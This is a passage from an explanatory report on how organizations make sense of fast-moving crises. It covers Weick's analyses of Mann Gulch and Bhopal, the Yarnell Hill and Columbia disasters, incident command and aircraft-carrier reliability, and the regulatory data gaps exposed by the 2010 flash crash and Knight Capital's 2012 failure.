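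Some firefighting specialists saw similar problems in the 1994 South Canyon fire, which killed 14 firefighters on Storm King Mountain in Colorado. The Forest Service workshop report called Weick's analysis "haunting" in light of what investigators found there. Putnam (1995), in *The collapse of decision making and organizational structure on Storm King Mountain*, argued that the fire community had learned a lot about how fires behave but too little about thinking, leadership and how crews work together. He wanted investigators to explain how stress and fear erode reasoning rather than assign blame. His argument suggests that Weick had identified a real problem, but it cannot confirm Weick's account of Mann Gulch.

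### Four sources of resilience

Weick proposes four things that can keep a group functioning when its formal structure fails. He drew on other research as well as on Mann Gulch, so not all of them depend on his reading of Maclean.

One is improvisation. Weick finds Dodge's escape fire surprising, because people under pressure usually fall back on their most practiced response. There is no evidence that Dodge had heard of the technique, and most of his experience was in timber, where it doesn't work. But he would have known that a fire needs fuel, and he would have known the Forest Service's emergency guidelines, which included starting a backfire if possible and choosing where the fire hits you. Weick suggests he combined these familiar ideas into a new one. People who routinely work in disorder may get better at improvising. National Park Service firefighters, for example, could often dispatch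 themselves to a fire, while Forest Service crews relied on dispatchers and rules.

Dodge's improvisation saved only him, though his crew might have followed him if they had understood what he was doing. Weick therefore recommends a virtual role system, in which each person keeps in mind everyone's role and how the roles fit together, and can take over any job that falls vacant. A smokejumper thinking like a foreman would have looked for escape routes all afternoon. Weick and a colleague saw a similar habit in aircraft carrier flight operations, where people who avoided accidents never started anything without making sure they had a way out.

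Smokejumpers also needed to doubt their own experience, which Weick calls an attitude of wisdom. Their job was to put out fires while the fires were small, so even a veteran might have learned little about big ones. People become less curious when they are so confident that they think they already know what is happening, or so cautious that they fear looking further will only make them less sure. Weick's example of the right balance is a ritual of the Naskapi, an Indigenous people of Canada, who heated caribou shoulder bones until they cracked and then hunted in the direction of the cracks. The cracks kept the hunters from returning to the same places out of habit, but reading them still took experience.

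The last source, respectful interaction, requires people to take one another's reports seriously, report honestly themselves, and not abandon their own perceptions just because others disagree. Before two Boeing 747s collided at Tenerife in 1977, the co-pilot of one had a strong hunch that the other was on the runway ahead, but he said nothing as his captain began to take off without clearance. Linguists who studied cockpit conversations found that junior crew members often softened their warnings, for instance by phrasing them as questions, and that the rest of the crew was less likely to follow up on a softened warning.

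Before anything goes wrong, leaders can encourage people to speak up. Airline captains whom examiners rated excellent spent more time than weaker captains on team building when a crew first formed. Their briefings weren't longer, but they talked less and listened more. One told his crew that the airline assigned seats by seniority, not competence, so he would appreciate hearing about anything they noticed. This is probably the best supported of Weick's proposals, because it comes from comparing crews rather than from a single disaster. It also suits crews of near strangers, who can't wait six weeks to become cohesive.

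### Finding out by acting at Bhopal

The smokejumpers had little chance to learn about their fire by trying things. People in most emergencies have some chance to do this, but trying things carries a risk, as Weick had argued in an earlier paper about Bhopal, India. In 1984, methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant there and killed thousands of people.

In *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, Weick (1988) argues that people often discover what a problem is only by doing something about it. An operator who sees a strange reading may tap the gauge, call a supervisor or carry on with a tea break, and is soon dealing partly with the results of that choice. Acting can therefore reveal the problem while making it worse. Doing nothing may be safer, but it leaves people confused. The plant's manual offered little help with a large leak that operators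 could not stop. It told them that the situation would determine the right action, but Weick thinks people often cannot know the right action until they have tried something.

At Bhopal, workers cleaning a pipe failed to insert a barrier that would have kept water out of a storage tank. Water got in and set off a chemical reaction. Managers had disconnected the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, partly to save electricity, so the tank heated up until its safety valves burst. The plant had few good sensors and relied on workers to notice when their eyes began to water, but supervisors paid little attention to that sign. Anyone who had walked over to the tank would have heard it gurgling and rumbling, but the company had cut the operating staff from 12 people per shift to 6, so fewer people could walk around the plant and fewer knew what to do.

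Earlier commitments made the situation harder to understand. Weick argues that when people publicly take a position that is hard to reverse, they justify it and stop considering that it could be wrong. Managers at Bhopal had announced that they had corrected every safety violation listed in a 1982 report, and afterward they took safety for granted. They had also chosen to keep the production process secret, partly to avoid alarming the public. During the leak, the staff turned off the warning siren after five minutes and did not restart it until gas had been escaping for 90 minutes. That delay mattered to the people living nearby whether or not the control room staff understood the chemistry.

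Weick relied on newspaper reports and other people's studies, and he admits that he may be exaggerating the importance of human action. He does so deliberately, to look for places where people could have intervened. But a half-staffed plant with no refrigeration would have been dangerous however well its operators reasoned. People learn from acting only if they compare the result with what they expected. Weick (2010) takes a harsher view in *Reflections on Enacted Sensemaking in the Bhopal Disaster*, concluding that people there had few doubts and rarely updated their ideas, and that the little they did prolonged the crisis.

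### A cohesive crew at Yarnell Hill

On June 30, 2013, the Yarnell Hill fire in Arizona killed 19 members of the Granite Mountain Hotshots. The crew was fully trained and had worked together for some time, so it did not have the weakness Weick saw at Mann Gulch. The fire was also far more complicated to manage than the one at Mann Gulch, with hundreds of firefighters, many aircraft and a threatened town.

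The crew was safe on ground that had already burned, but left it to cross an unburnt hillside toward a homestead that firefighters considered "bomb proof". A ridge hid the approaching fire, which overran them a quarter of a mile from the homestead. Only their lookout, who was elsewhere, survived.

Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020), in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, blame "trigger traps", in which changes come so fast that people keep returning to the first stage of interpretation and never reach a settled understanding. A large fire can create its own winds and storms, and each change forces firefighters to reconsider what is happening. At Yarnell Hill, a 2:02 p.m. report warned of possible thunderstorms with winds of 35 to 45 miles per hour, which did not arrive as forecast. Another at 3:26 warned of winds of 40 to 50. The wind shifted at about 3:50, but the stronger winds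 did not reach the south end of the fire until 4:30.

This evidence fits at least as well with the explanation that the crew wrongly concluded the worst had passed, rather than getting trapped in endless reassessment. The official investigators thought the crew might have mistaken the 3:50 shift for the event in the forecast. Parrish and colleagues themselves suggest that the crew may have dismissed the earlier warning as a false alarm, and that repeated warnings may have dulled their attention. Neither explanation is certain, because the study relies on the official report and published books, and nobody can ask the 19 men why they moved.

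The breakdown in communication is easier to establish. The hotshots had told others they were on burned ground, and people assumed they would stay there. Radio traffic was heavy, so the hotshots may have kept quiet about their move to avoid adding to it. During the last half hour, incident command, the organization directing the response, had almost no direct information about them. An air tanker carrying 11,400 gallons of fire suppressant was circling nearby, but its crew did not know where the hotshots were or whether they needed help.

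Weick, writing about the South Canyon fire for the USDA Forest Service, had already described how firefighters customarily treated silence as good news. At Yarnell Hill, that assumption left the commanders believing the crew was still where it had been earlier in the afternoon. Parrish and colleagues suggest automatically sending every firefighter's GPS position to the command post. That would have corrected the commanders' error, but not the crew's mistaken beliefs about the wind. To address such beliefs, Parrish and colleagues suggest appointing someone to argue against the prevailing view.

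### Holding a wrong account too firmly

In July 2005, London police mistook Jean Charles de Menezes for a suicide bomber and shot him dead at Stockwell Underground station. In *The contraction of meaning*, Cornelissen, Mantere and Vaara (2014) analyzed real-time data from the operation instead of relying on what people remembered decades later.

"The Contraction of Meaning" found that the officers built up their shared belief over a series of exchanges. What they said, the emotions they felt and expressed, and the physical cues around them combined to strengthen it. Along the way they stopped considering other interpretations, which is the contraction in the title. The officers detected a man and acted together, but they were wrong about who he was.

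A routine label can have a similar effect. Holt and Cornelissen describe how NASA staff sorted anomalies into "in-family" problems, which they had seen before and understood, and "out-of-family" ones. When debris struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia 82 seconds into its last launch, in 2003, staff classified the strike as in-family. The code was so easy to use that people could treat an unexplained event as one they already understood. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

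Weick argues that the men at Mann Gulch could not make sense of their foreman's order, whereas the police at Stockwell mistook Jean Charles de Menezes for a suicide bomber. These failures call for nearly opposite responses. Confused people need somebody to give them a rough explanation quickly, and they need enough trust to act on it. People who are committed to a mistaken explanation need somebody to ask what else could explain the same facts. Always obeying the leader would probably have saved the smokejumpers, but it would not have saved de Menezes. Stopping to question an explanation is also risky, since officers who hesitate over a real bomber may let many people die.

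## Which emergency organizations kept a shared picture under pressure?

Emergency services often send people who barely know one another into fast-changing situations, as the Forest Service did at Mann Gulch. American fire services deal with this through the Incident Command System, a standard way of organizing a response so that even strangers know who reports to whom. The US Navy's aircraft carriers, whose crews also change constantly, developed similar methods by trial and error. Both have impressive records, but it is hard to establish how much the methods contributed.

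### One commander and a plan that expires

Fire services developed the Incident Command System in the 1970s for forest fires. The Department of Homeland Security later required every level of government to use it, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*.

Every incident has one commander at a time. The first is usually the senior person on the first crew to arrive. Everyone else answers to a single supervisor, who should oversee three to seven people, ideally about five. If each oversees five, a commander and two layers of supervisors can direct 125 people, and the commander needs to talk regularly to only five.

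On a large incident, the commander's staff normally includes the chiefs of four sections, which FEMA's *NIMS Basic* (2006) lists as operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. The operations staff fight the fire while the planning staff track the situation and everyone's location, so someone who isn't fighting the fire is responsible for the shared picture.

The planning staff also write a new action plan for each operational period, which often lasts 12 or 24 hours. This is a form of time pacing, like the scheduled reviews at the computer firms. A plan written on that schedule can't keep up with a fire that turns within minutes, as the one at Yarnell Hill did, so crews still have to report changes as they happen.

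Knowledge can also be lost when the commander changes. Noggin, a company that sells crisis-management software, restates the official rule that a commander may hand over only with a briefing that covers everything needed to continue safely. When several agencies have legal authority over the same emergency, their leaders can form a unified command and agree on common objectives.

### Changing the structure during the emergency

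Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied one fire department to find out why its version of this system was so flexible. The system looks like a rigid bureaucracy, and bureaucracies are supposed to cope badly with surprises.

They found that officers kept changing the structure during an incident, adding positions as the emergency grew and moving people between roles. If an approach was failing, officers could pull everyone back and start again with a different structure. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes how responders restructure the whole response when they realize that a supposed garage fire involves hazardous materials. They can do this quickly because everyone has learned the same set of roles, so the commander doesn't have to explain each new one.

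Authority also shifted to whoever knew most about the problem, such as a firefighter trained to handle chemicals, although the commander remained formally in charge. Firefighters could improvise within limits, but they were not supposed to go off and act on their own, partly because the commander would then have a false idea of where they were.

Bigley and Roberts also found that the department treated keeping the shared picture as a task in itself. Officers built an account of the incident, passed it on at handovers and revised it as crews reported back. The commander needed a broad view of the incident, while a crew leader needed a detailed view of one part and some idea of how it affected neighboring crews. This difference in what each role needed is close to Endsley and Jones's advice to share only what people need in common.

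They explain plausibly how the system can work, but they did not study a less reliable department for comparison. A badly run department might have the same positions and handover rules.

### Listening for mistakes on an aircraft carrier

A senior naval officer explained carrier operations by asking his listener to imagine San Francisco Airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, where planes land and take off at half the usual interval and most of the people handling them are about 20 years old. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) observed flight operations on two carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under a total of four captains.

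Nearly everyone who helped land an aircraft took part in a constant exchange over several channels at once. The researchers could make little sense of it at first, but gradually realized that experienced sailors were listening mainly for anything that differed from the correct routine. For each landing, separate teams set four engines by hand to match the weight and speed of the incoming plane, so that the cables would stop it safely. Up to a dozen people around the ship might be monitoring the settings, and people in two places repeated them aloud.

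Extra communication did not help the fire-rescue and police teams in Endsley and Jones's account. It probably helped a carrier's crew because they knew in advance what each message should be, so they noticed a wrong number immediately.

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations people worked much more as equals, because events on deck moved too quickly for anyone to consult the chain of command. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the obligation to halt flight operations on seeing a danger. Officers might review the decision later, but they did not punish sailors for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulated those who were right. Officers from different units planned the next day's flights by bargaining in person and by phone, and a superior stepped in only when they could not agree, which was rare.

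Rochlin and colleagues thought rank still mattered. Stable ranks and clear promotion rules gave officers little reason to hoard information or undermine one another, as executives had done at some of the computer firms. One officer described the different ways of organizing as overlays that the crew placed on the formal structure at different times.

The crew managed this despite a turnover of almost 100% about every 40 months. Rochlin and colleagues argue that the turnover even helped, because everyone was always teaching or learning a job, and newcomers kept questioning how things were done. Long-serving petty officers preserved what the written manuals left out. Most officers also knew several jobs besides their own, as Weick had wanted the smokejumpers to.

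### Five habits and an objection

The carrier study helped found the high-reliability school, which studies organizations that do dangerous work but have fewer serious accidents than expected. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts traces the school to work that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. Weick joined soon afterward.

Weick and his colleagues later described five habits that such organizations share. They pay attention to small failures, since these may be early signs of a large one. They are reluctant to simplify, so they don't accept the first convenient label for a problem. They stay sensitive to operations, meaning what is happening on the deck or at the fire. They build resilience, the ability to contain an error and recover from it. And they defer to expertise, letting the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank.

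The sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power plants, will eventually have a disaster however well people run them. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators may not be able to see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next so quickly that there is little time to step in. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, so there is usually time to correct a mistake.

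Tight coupling and complexity also call for opposite kinds of management. A tightly coupled system needs central control and exact obedience to procedures, because people have no time to work things out. If the system is also complex, people on the spot need freedom to act, because no procedure covers an interaction nobody foresaw. Perrow thought an organization could not provide both. Adding alarms and backups may not help either, since each is one more part that can interact with the others. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle, accepts this point about alarms and backups and warns against blind faith in redundant warning systems.

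### Three requests for a picture of Columbia

On January 17, 2003, the day after Columbia's launch, NASA's photo analysts saw on video of the launch that a piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing. It was the biggest foam strike they had ever seen, and they could not tell what damage it had done. They emailed a video clip to hundreds of people. Over the next few days, staff asked three times for the US military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

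| Day of flight | Who asked | Who received the request | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bob Page, head of the photo analysts | Wayne Hale, a launch manager | Hale phoned a military representative on day 7 |
| 6 | Bob White, a manager at the main contractor | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin phoned a military support office |
| 6 | Rodney Rocha, co-leader of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, an engineering manager | Shack replied the next day that the program was not requesting images |

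On the seventh day the military began looking for a way to take the pictures. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and they told her nobody did. She did not ask the team analyzing the strike. Ham later said that no engineer had approached her and that she could not find out who wanted the pictures, CBS News reported. The engineers thought management had considered their request and refused it.

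The team then heard that it would need to show a "mandatory" need for pictures, but it needed the pictures to find out how serious the damage was. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He did not want to jump the chain of command, so he printed the email and showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. Other team members told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that they might have faced ridicule for raising contrary views.

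NASA detected the foam strike within a day, and its engineers knew they needed better images to judge the damage. In emails on the seventh day, several managers correctly recognized that a large enough piece of foam could destroy a shuttle. But they already saw this strike as damage to repair after landing, partly because foam had hit earlier shuttles without disaster. The contractor had at first classified the strike as "out-of-family", meaning outside past experience, which is why a team was studying it. By the seventh day, a NASA safety official was hearing that it was "in-family".

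The managers did defer to an expert, but to the wrong one. Calvin Schomburg, whom they trusted on heat protection, told them the damage would be minor. He knew about the shuttle's tiles but was not an expert on the carbon panels along the front of the wing, which the foam might also have hit. Nobody questioned the limits of his knowledge. The engineers' analysis had similar problems. Their computer model was not designed for debris of this size, and when it predicted damage deeper than the tiles, they used their judgment to discount the result.

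Pictures of the damage might have saved Columbia's crew. At the board's request, NASA calculated that the shuttle's supplies could have lasted until February 15 and that another shuttle, Atlantis, could have been ready to launch by February 10. The board called a rescue "challenging but feasible". Managers would have had to be sure of the damage before the seventh day of the flight, launch Atlantis without a flaw, and be willing to expose a second crew to the same risk from foam.

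### Did the habits fail, or were they missing?

Columbia does not fit Perrow's theory very well. The shuttle was complex, but engineers suspected the dangerous interaction almost immediately and had two weeks before reentry. High-reliability theorists can reasonably answer that NASA lacked the habits they recommend. Managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first glimmer of a problem, but the board concluded that this "did not reflect reality". A sailor on an aircraft carrier could halt flights before explaining why, while NASA's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe before anyone would take a picture of it.

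If the school gives this answer after every disaster, an organization counts as highly reliable only until it has an accident, and no accident can count against the theory. Before the accident, experts regarded the shuttle program as one of the best organizations of its type at solving unexpected problems. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to judge an organization's habits before they knew its results.

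The school has a better reply to Perrow's argument about authority. Carriers did combine central control with local freedom, by changing how they worked as circumstances changed and by giving everyone on deck the power to halt operations. This narrow power hardly interferes with central control, because a sailor can use it without understanding the whole ship or coordinating with anyone else. But it works only where stopping is reasonably safe, which it was not for Columbia's crew, who could not simply remain in orbit.

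Part of the disagreement is over whether it matters more that accidents happen at all or how often they happen. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole US fleet had made six or seven serious errors in setting the landing engines over 20 years, or about one per million settings. A typical deployment involved 30,000 to 40,000 settings, so at that rate one carrier would make a serious error about once every 25 to 33 deployments. Perrow could point out that the errors never stop entirely, while the school could reply that very few organizations do anything a million times with only one serious mistake.

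### How good is the evidence?

None of this research compares similar organizations with and without these structures, so it can't measure how much difference the structures make. The Enterprise had handled 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, without a recorded error that cost an aircraft. At the fleet's estimated error rate, a ship would have about a 37% chance of getting that far without a serious error, so the record doesn't show that the Enterprise was better than other carriers. A count of the wrong settings that somebody caught in time would have shown much more directly how well the cross-checking worked, but the Navy didn't keep one.

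The closest thing to an experiment came when the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training to save money. The crew completed its exercise, but Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to people and equipment. This suggests that performance depended on practice as well as on how the crew was organized. However, the evidence comes from one ship, and the observers already believed that training mattered.

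The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report draws a comparison with the US Navy's nuclear reactor program, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That record is impressive for a technology Perrow considered especially dangerous, but it is too short to rule out a true rate of about one accident every 2,000 reactor-years. The program encouraged minority opinions, and if nobody disagreed, managers were responsible for examining the question critically themselves. It also had carefully designed reactors and long-serving leaders, so its safety record can't be credited to these habits alone.

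In the other comparison, US Air Force space launches checked by an independent organization failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial launches. This supports independent checking, but the two groups probably also differed in their rockets, budgets and tolerance for risk.

Incident command has a more mixed record. *Naturalistic observations of multiteam interaction networks* (2023) reports that communication and coordination broke down among four separate command structures after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which probably added to the damage and the 1,833 deaths. Incident command was already federal policy, but congressional investigators found that many of the officials involved had too little training in it. At Yarnell Hill, however, trained firefighters were using incident command, and the leaders still lost track of a crew.

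Governments continue to rely on the system. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) sets minimum training for staff who may have to respond to an incident, as federal law requires. A completed course shows that someone has learned the roles, but not whether a particular group will keep one another informed in a real emergency. In the Netherlands, NIPV's *Situational incident command in the fire service* compares approaches to command in simulations and proposes changing the current one. According to its foreword, the change would improve results and match what fire crews actually do, which implies that the official system does not match it very well.

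### Practice, familiar emergencies and quick results

The successful crews had trained together, or at least for the same roles. Before deployment, a carrier's crew spent many weeks handling aircraft, first one at a time and then in gradually larger numbers. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's managers had rehearsed mainly for emergencies during launch and ascent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended training them for uncertain emergencies later in a mission, together with the engineers and contractors they would need to consult.

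The crews also mostly faced emergencies of a known kind. A carrier lands aircraft thousands of times per deployment, so sailors know what a normal landing sounds like. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy's written rules as a book of historical errors, which is useful as long as new errors resemble old ones. Firefighters can reorganize when a garage fire becomes a chemical fire because they have prepared for both, whereas nobody at NASA had seen a foam strike this large.

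Finally, the crews learned quickly whether they were right. A deck crew sees immediately whether a plane has stopped, and a fire crew can often see within minutes whether its water is working. Officials fighting an epidemic may wait weeks to learn whether a measure has worked, and meanwhile their main problem may be finding out what is going on. The IBM Center for The Business of Government describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had to adapt incident command for such crises. People can even draw the wrong lesson from slow feedback, as NASA did when shuttles kept returning safely after foam had hit them.

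## What could firms and regulators see when trading ran faster than people?

Every trade produces a price that other traders can see at once, but the price doesn't show why it changed. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, prices in the US stock and futures markets fell by more than 5% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. This "flash crash" briefly wiped out about $1 trillion in share value. Anyone with a trading screen could watch prices fall, but nobody could explain the cause at the time.

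The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates stocks, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Their staffs took nearly five months to publish a full explanation.

### Nineteen minutes of selling

Markets had been falling all day on bad news about European government debt. At about 2:32 p.m., a large investor began selling E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500 index of large US companies, to protect itself against further losses. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager. It wanted to sell 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). A computer program did the selling and finished at about 2:51.

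The program aimed to make up 9% of all trading in the contract, whatever the price. At that rate, about 830,000 contracts must have changed hands in 19 minutes. Trading volume was a misleading sign of how much the market could absorb that day, though it is usually a fair one, because much of it came from high-frequency traders. These firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much for long. They bought contracts from the big seller and other investors, then sold them again, often to one another. To keep its 9% share, the program had to sell about 99 contracts for every 1,000 that everyone else traded, so it sold more as these firms passed the same contracts among themselves.

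Meanwhile, many trading firms' systems paused, as they were set to do after a large price move, so that staff could check what was going on. According to the two agencies' final report, some traders feared that a catastrophe had occurred and they had not heard about it yet. Each firm had good reason to pause, but together they left the market with very few buyers.

At about 2:45, the E-mini lost more than 1% of its value in roughly half a second, and almost half of that drop took five milliseconds. No person could have noticed the drop in time to respond. The exchange's computers then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price began to rise.

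Some shares kept falling after the halt in futures, as CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, pointed out. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at one cent almost two and a half minutes after the halt. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares, but other exchanges had not, so orders moved to places that may have had fewer buyers. Some orders met "stub quotes", absurdly low or high prices that dealers posted only because a rule required them to always offer to buy and sell. About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, and the rest fell further, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

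### Why the explanation took 147 days

The Fiscal Times reported that the heads of the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq blamed each other on television while the SEC realized it lacked the information to explain the crash. Twelve days after the crash, the SEC and CFTC published preliminary findings, mostly hypotheses. Staff had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but could not completely rule them out. The final report came out 147 days after the crash, on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

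The agencies learned about the futures market much sooner. On May 11, five days after the crash, CFTC chairman Gary Gensler told Congress about an account that had only sold from about 2:32 to 2:51. The E-mini traded on a single exchange, whose records linked each trade to an account. About 250 firms had handled trades for thousands of accounts during that hour, but CFTC staff could quickly identify the ten largest buyers and the ten largest sellers.

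No single organization held such a record for stocks, which trade on many exchanges and private systems at once. The CFTC and SEC wrote that trading took place in microseconds, but that the process for collecting data was "neither standardized nor fully automated". SEC staff had to request records from the exchanges, then check and combine them.

Regulators could request trading records from brokers, but the responses were not much help in reconstructing a fast event. The standard form, called a blue sheet, listed completed trades but not changed or canceled orders. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) notes that a later rule on large traders added a field for the time of each trade. A separate industry audit trail included orders but did not cover all listed stocks until 2011.

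These records were also hard to combine because brokers used their own account numbers, so an investor who traded through three brokers could look like three investors. The brokers' clocks disagreed too, since industry rules let a clock be wrong by at least a second. If one clock is a second fast and another a second slow, the combined record can show a response before the event that caused it. Investigators need the correct order to tell whether falling futures dragged down shares or the other way around.

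Two weeks after the crash, the SEC chairman told Congress that the agency was already working with exchanges on limits to price moves in individual stocks, while its staff was still trying to understand the causes.

### Who caused the crash?

The final report began with the 75,000-contract sale, and many people took this to mean that one clumsy seller had crashed the market. Chilton read it differently, saying "there was no one culprit". In his account, markets were already nervous and sellers were struggling to find buyers when the big sale put the market into shock.

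The agencies' own reports also contain evidence against blaming the seller alone. In May, the CFTC and SEC noted that this trader and others had made hedges of similar size before. The trader also sold more than half of its total while prices recovered, since the final report says the program had sold about 35,000 contracts when the market hit bottom. A sale of that size was therefore not enough to cause a crash by itself, but it could have caused one in a market where buyers were already scarce.

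Other people blamed high-frequency traders. Economists who analyzed the exchange's detailed records concluded that these firms made the crash worse by selling contracts in competition with the investors they had just bought from, but did not trigger it. This conclusion fits the sequence of events better than the claim that fast traders attacked a healthy market.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' home in London, with manipulating the E-mini market. To make other traders think many people wanted to sell, he had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. On the day of the crash, according to the CFTC, his orders at times made up more than a fifth of all the sell orders waiting in the market. He canceled them a few minutes before the price hit bottom.

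Sarao's guilty plea in 2016 established that he had spoofed, but not how much he had contributed to the crash. He had used similar methods on many other days without a crash, so the argument that weakens the case against Waddell & Reed also applies to him.

The early search may have missed Sarao because it focused on accounts that had bought or sold the most. His influence came largely from orders that never became trades. But the exchange had those orders in its records, and it had questioned some of his trading in 2009. In the futures market, then, the main difficulty was interpreting the data. Investigators had it within days but took years to see that these canceled orders might be part of the explanation.

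### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Knight Capital's failure on August 1, 2012 began inside the firm, and all the relevant information was on its own computers. Knight, one of the largest traders of US shares, used a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In the days before the failure, a technician installed new software for the router but missed one of its eight servers.

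That server still contained a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old program on, so some customer orders now activated it. The program was supposed to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. But years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares, and nobody had tested the program since, so it kept sending orders.

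Knight's computers began reporting an error at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened. They sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, so staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC found that the emails had given Knight a chance to fix the problem before trading began.

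After the market opened, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The trades involved 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Knight took 45 minutes to stop the router and lost over $460 million.

During those 45 minutes, orders kept going out while technicians looked for the fault. They had reason to suspect the newest software, which is at fault in many failures, so they tried removing it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made matters worse, because incoming orders then set off the old program on those servers as well. In his work on Bhopal, Weick had described this risk of learning by acting.

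Knight's managers also had a poor view of the firm's growing losses. Their main risk screen sent no automatic warnings, so somebody had to watch it. It did not display the limits for each account, so that person had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the screen was not connected to the router, so exceeding the firm's limits did not stop new orders.

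Knight's computers had detected the error, but no person had noticed it. Like the FBI records before September 11, the warnings didn't reach anyone who would use them. Reading the emails might not have been enough, because they referred to the old program by its internal name, which would have meant little to an employee who had never worked with it. The firm needed to send the warning to someone who knew the router and had the authority to keep it off at 9:30. Alerts also have to be fairly rare, because people who receive dozens of harmless error messages every morning will soon stop opening them.

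### The SEC's first new system

The SEC responded to the flash crash with two data systems. It began using the quicker and cheaper one, the Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS), in January 2013. MIDAS gathers the data feeds that exchanges already sell to traders and the public feeds that combine prices from the whole market. Its records include orders posted on exchanges, changes to those orders, cancellations and trades, all timed to the microsecond. SEC staff can use it to replay a burst of trading without first asking each exchange for data.

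Because the SEC bought an existing commercial product, it had MIDAS working less than three years after the crash and paid only a few million dollars a year. But the feeds do not identify investors or show what happens to an order before it reaches an exchange, such as when one broker passes it to another. MIDAS can therefore help staff find out how a price fell, but not who was behind the selling.

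### Following every order

The more ambitious system is the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records every order in US stocks and stock options from start to finish. The SEC proposed it on May 26, 2010, 20 days after the flash crash, adopted the rule in 2012, and approved the exchanges' plan for building it in 2016. Brokers started reporting in stages in 2020, and the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the proposal.

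Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker sends the order to a second firm, which splits it between two exchanges. Each firm and exchange reports what it received, what it did and when, and gives the order an identifying code. The central system matches the codes across the reports, then assigns a single number to the whole chain. A regulator can search for that number and see the order's entire history, including any canceled parts.

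A separate code lets regulators follow one customer across several brokers. The broker converts the customer's Social Security number into another value, and an isolated part of the system converts that value again. The trail never receives the original number. The method works less well for foreign customers, who may use different identity documents with different brokers and so get several codes.

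Matching all these reports takes time:

| Deadline (Eastern Time) | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 a.m., one day after the trade | Brokers and exchanges submit their reports |
| Noon, one day after | The system notifies them of errors |
| 8 a.m., two days after | Regulators can see the raw data |
| 8 a.m., three days after | Brokers and exchanges submit corrections |
| 8 a.m., six days after | Regulators can see corrected and linked records |

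The SEC's 2010 proposal for the audit trail would have required firms to report in real time. After firms objected to the cost and difficulty, the final rule gave them until the next morning. Staff therefore use the trail to investigate events that are already over. This is still a big improvement on 2010, when staff spent months assembling a record, because they can now start with a nearly complete one after about a week.

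Even this record would have left out the beginning of the flash crash. The trail does not cover futures, so SEC staff could not have used it to find the 75,000-contract sale or Sarao's canceled orders. They would have seen heavy selling reach the stock market, but would have needed the CFTC's help to trace its source.

### Cost, privacy and the 2026 overhaul

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Later savings brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, still almost three times the estimate. The main reason is that trading activity grew far more than planned. The system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, about ten times the 14.6 trillion records a year that its designers expected. Each record costs less to process than planned. The original estimate works out at about $3.80 per million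 records, and even the first 2025 budget comes to only about $1.60 per million at the 2024 volume.

Some of the savings have reduced what regulators can look up. The exchanges may now delete all data after three years and many options quotes after six months. The authorities charged Sarao almost five years after the flash crash. Under a three-year limit, the raw records of that day would have been gone by then unless an investigator had already saved them.

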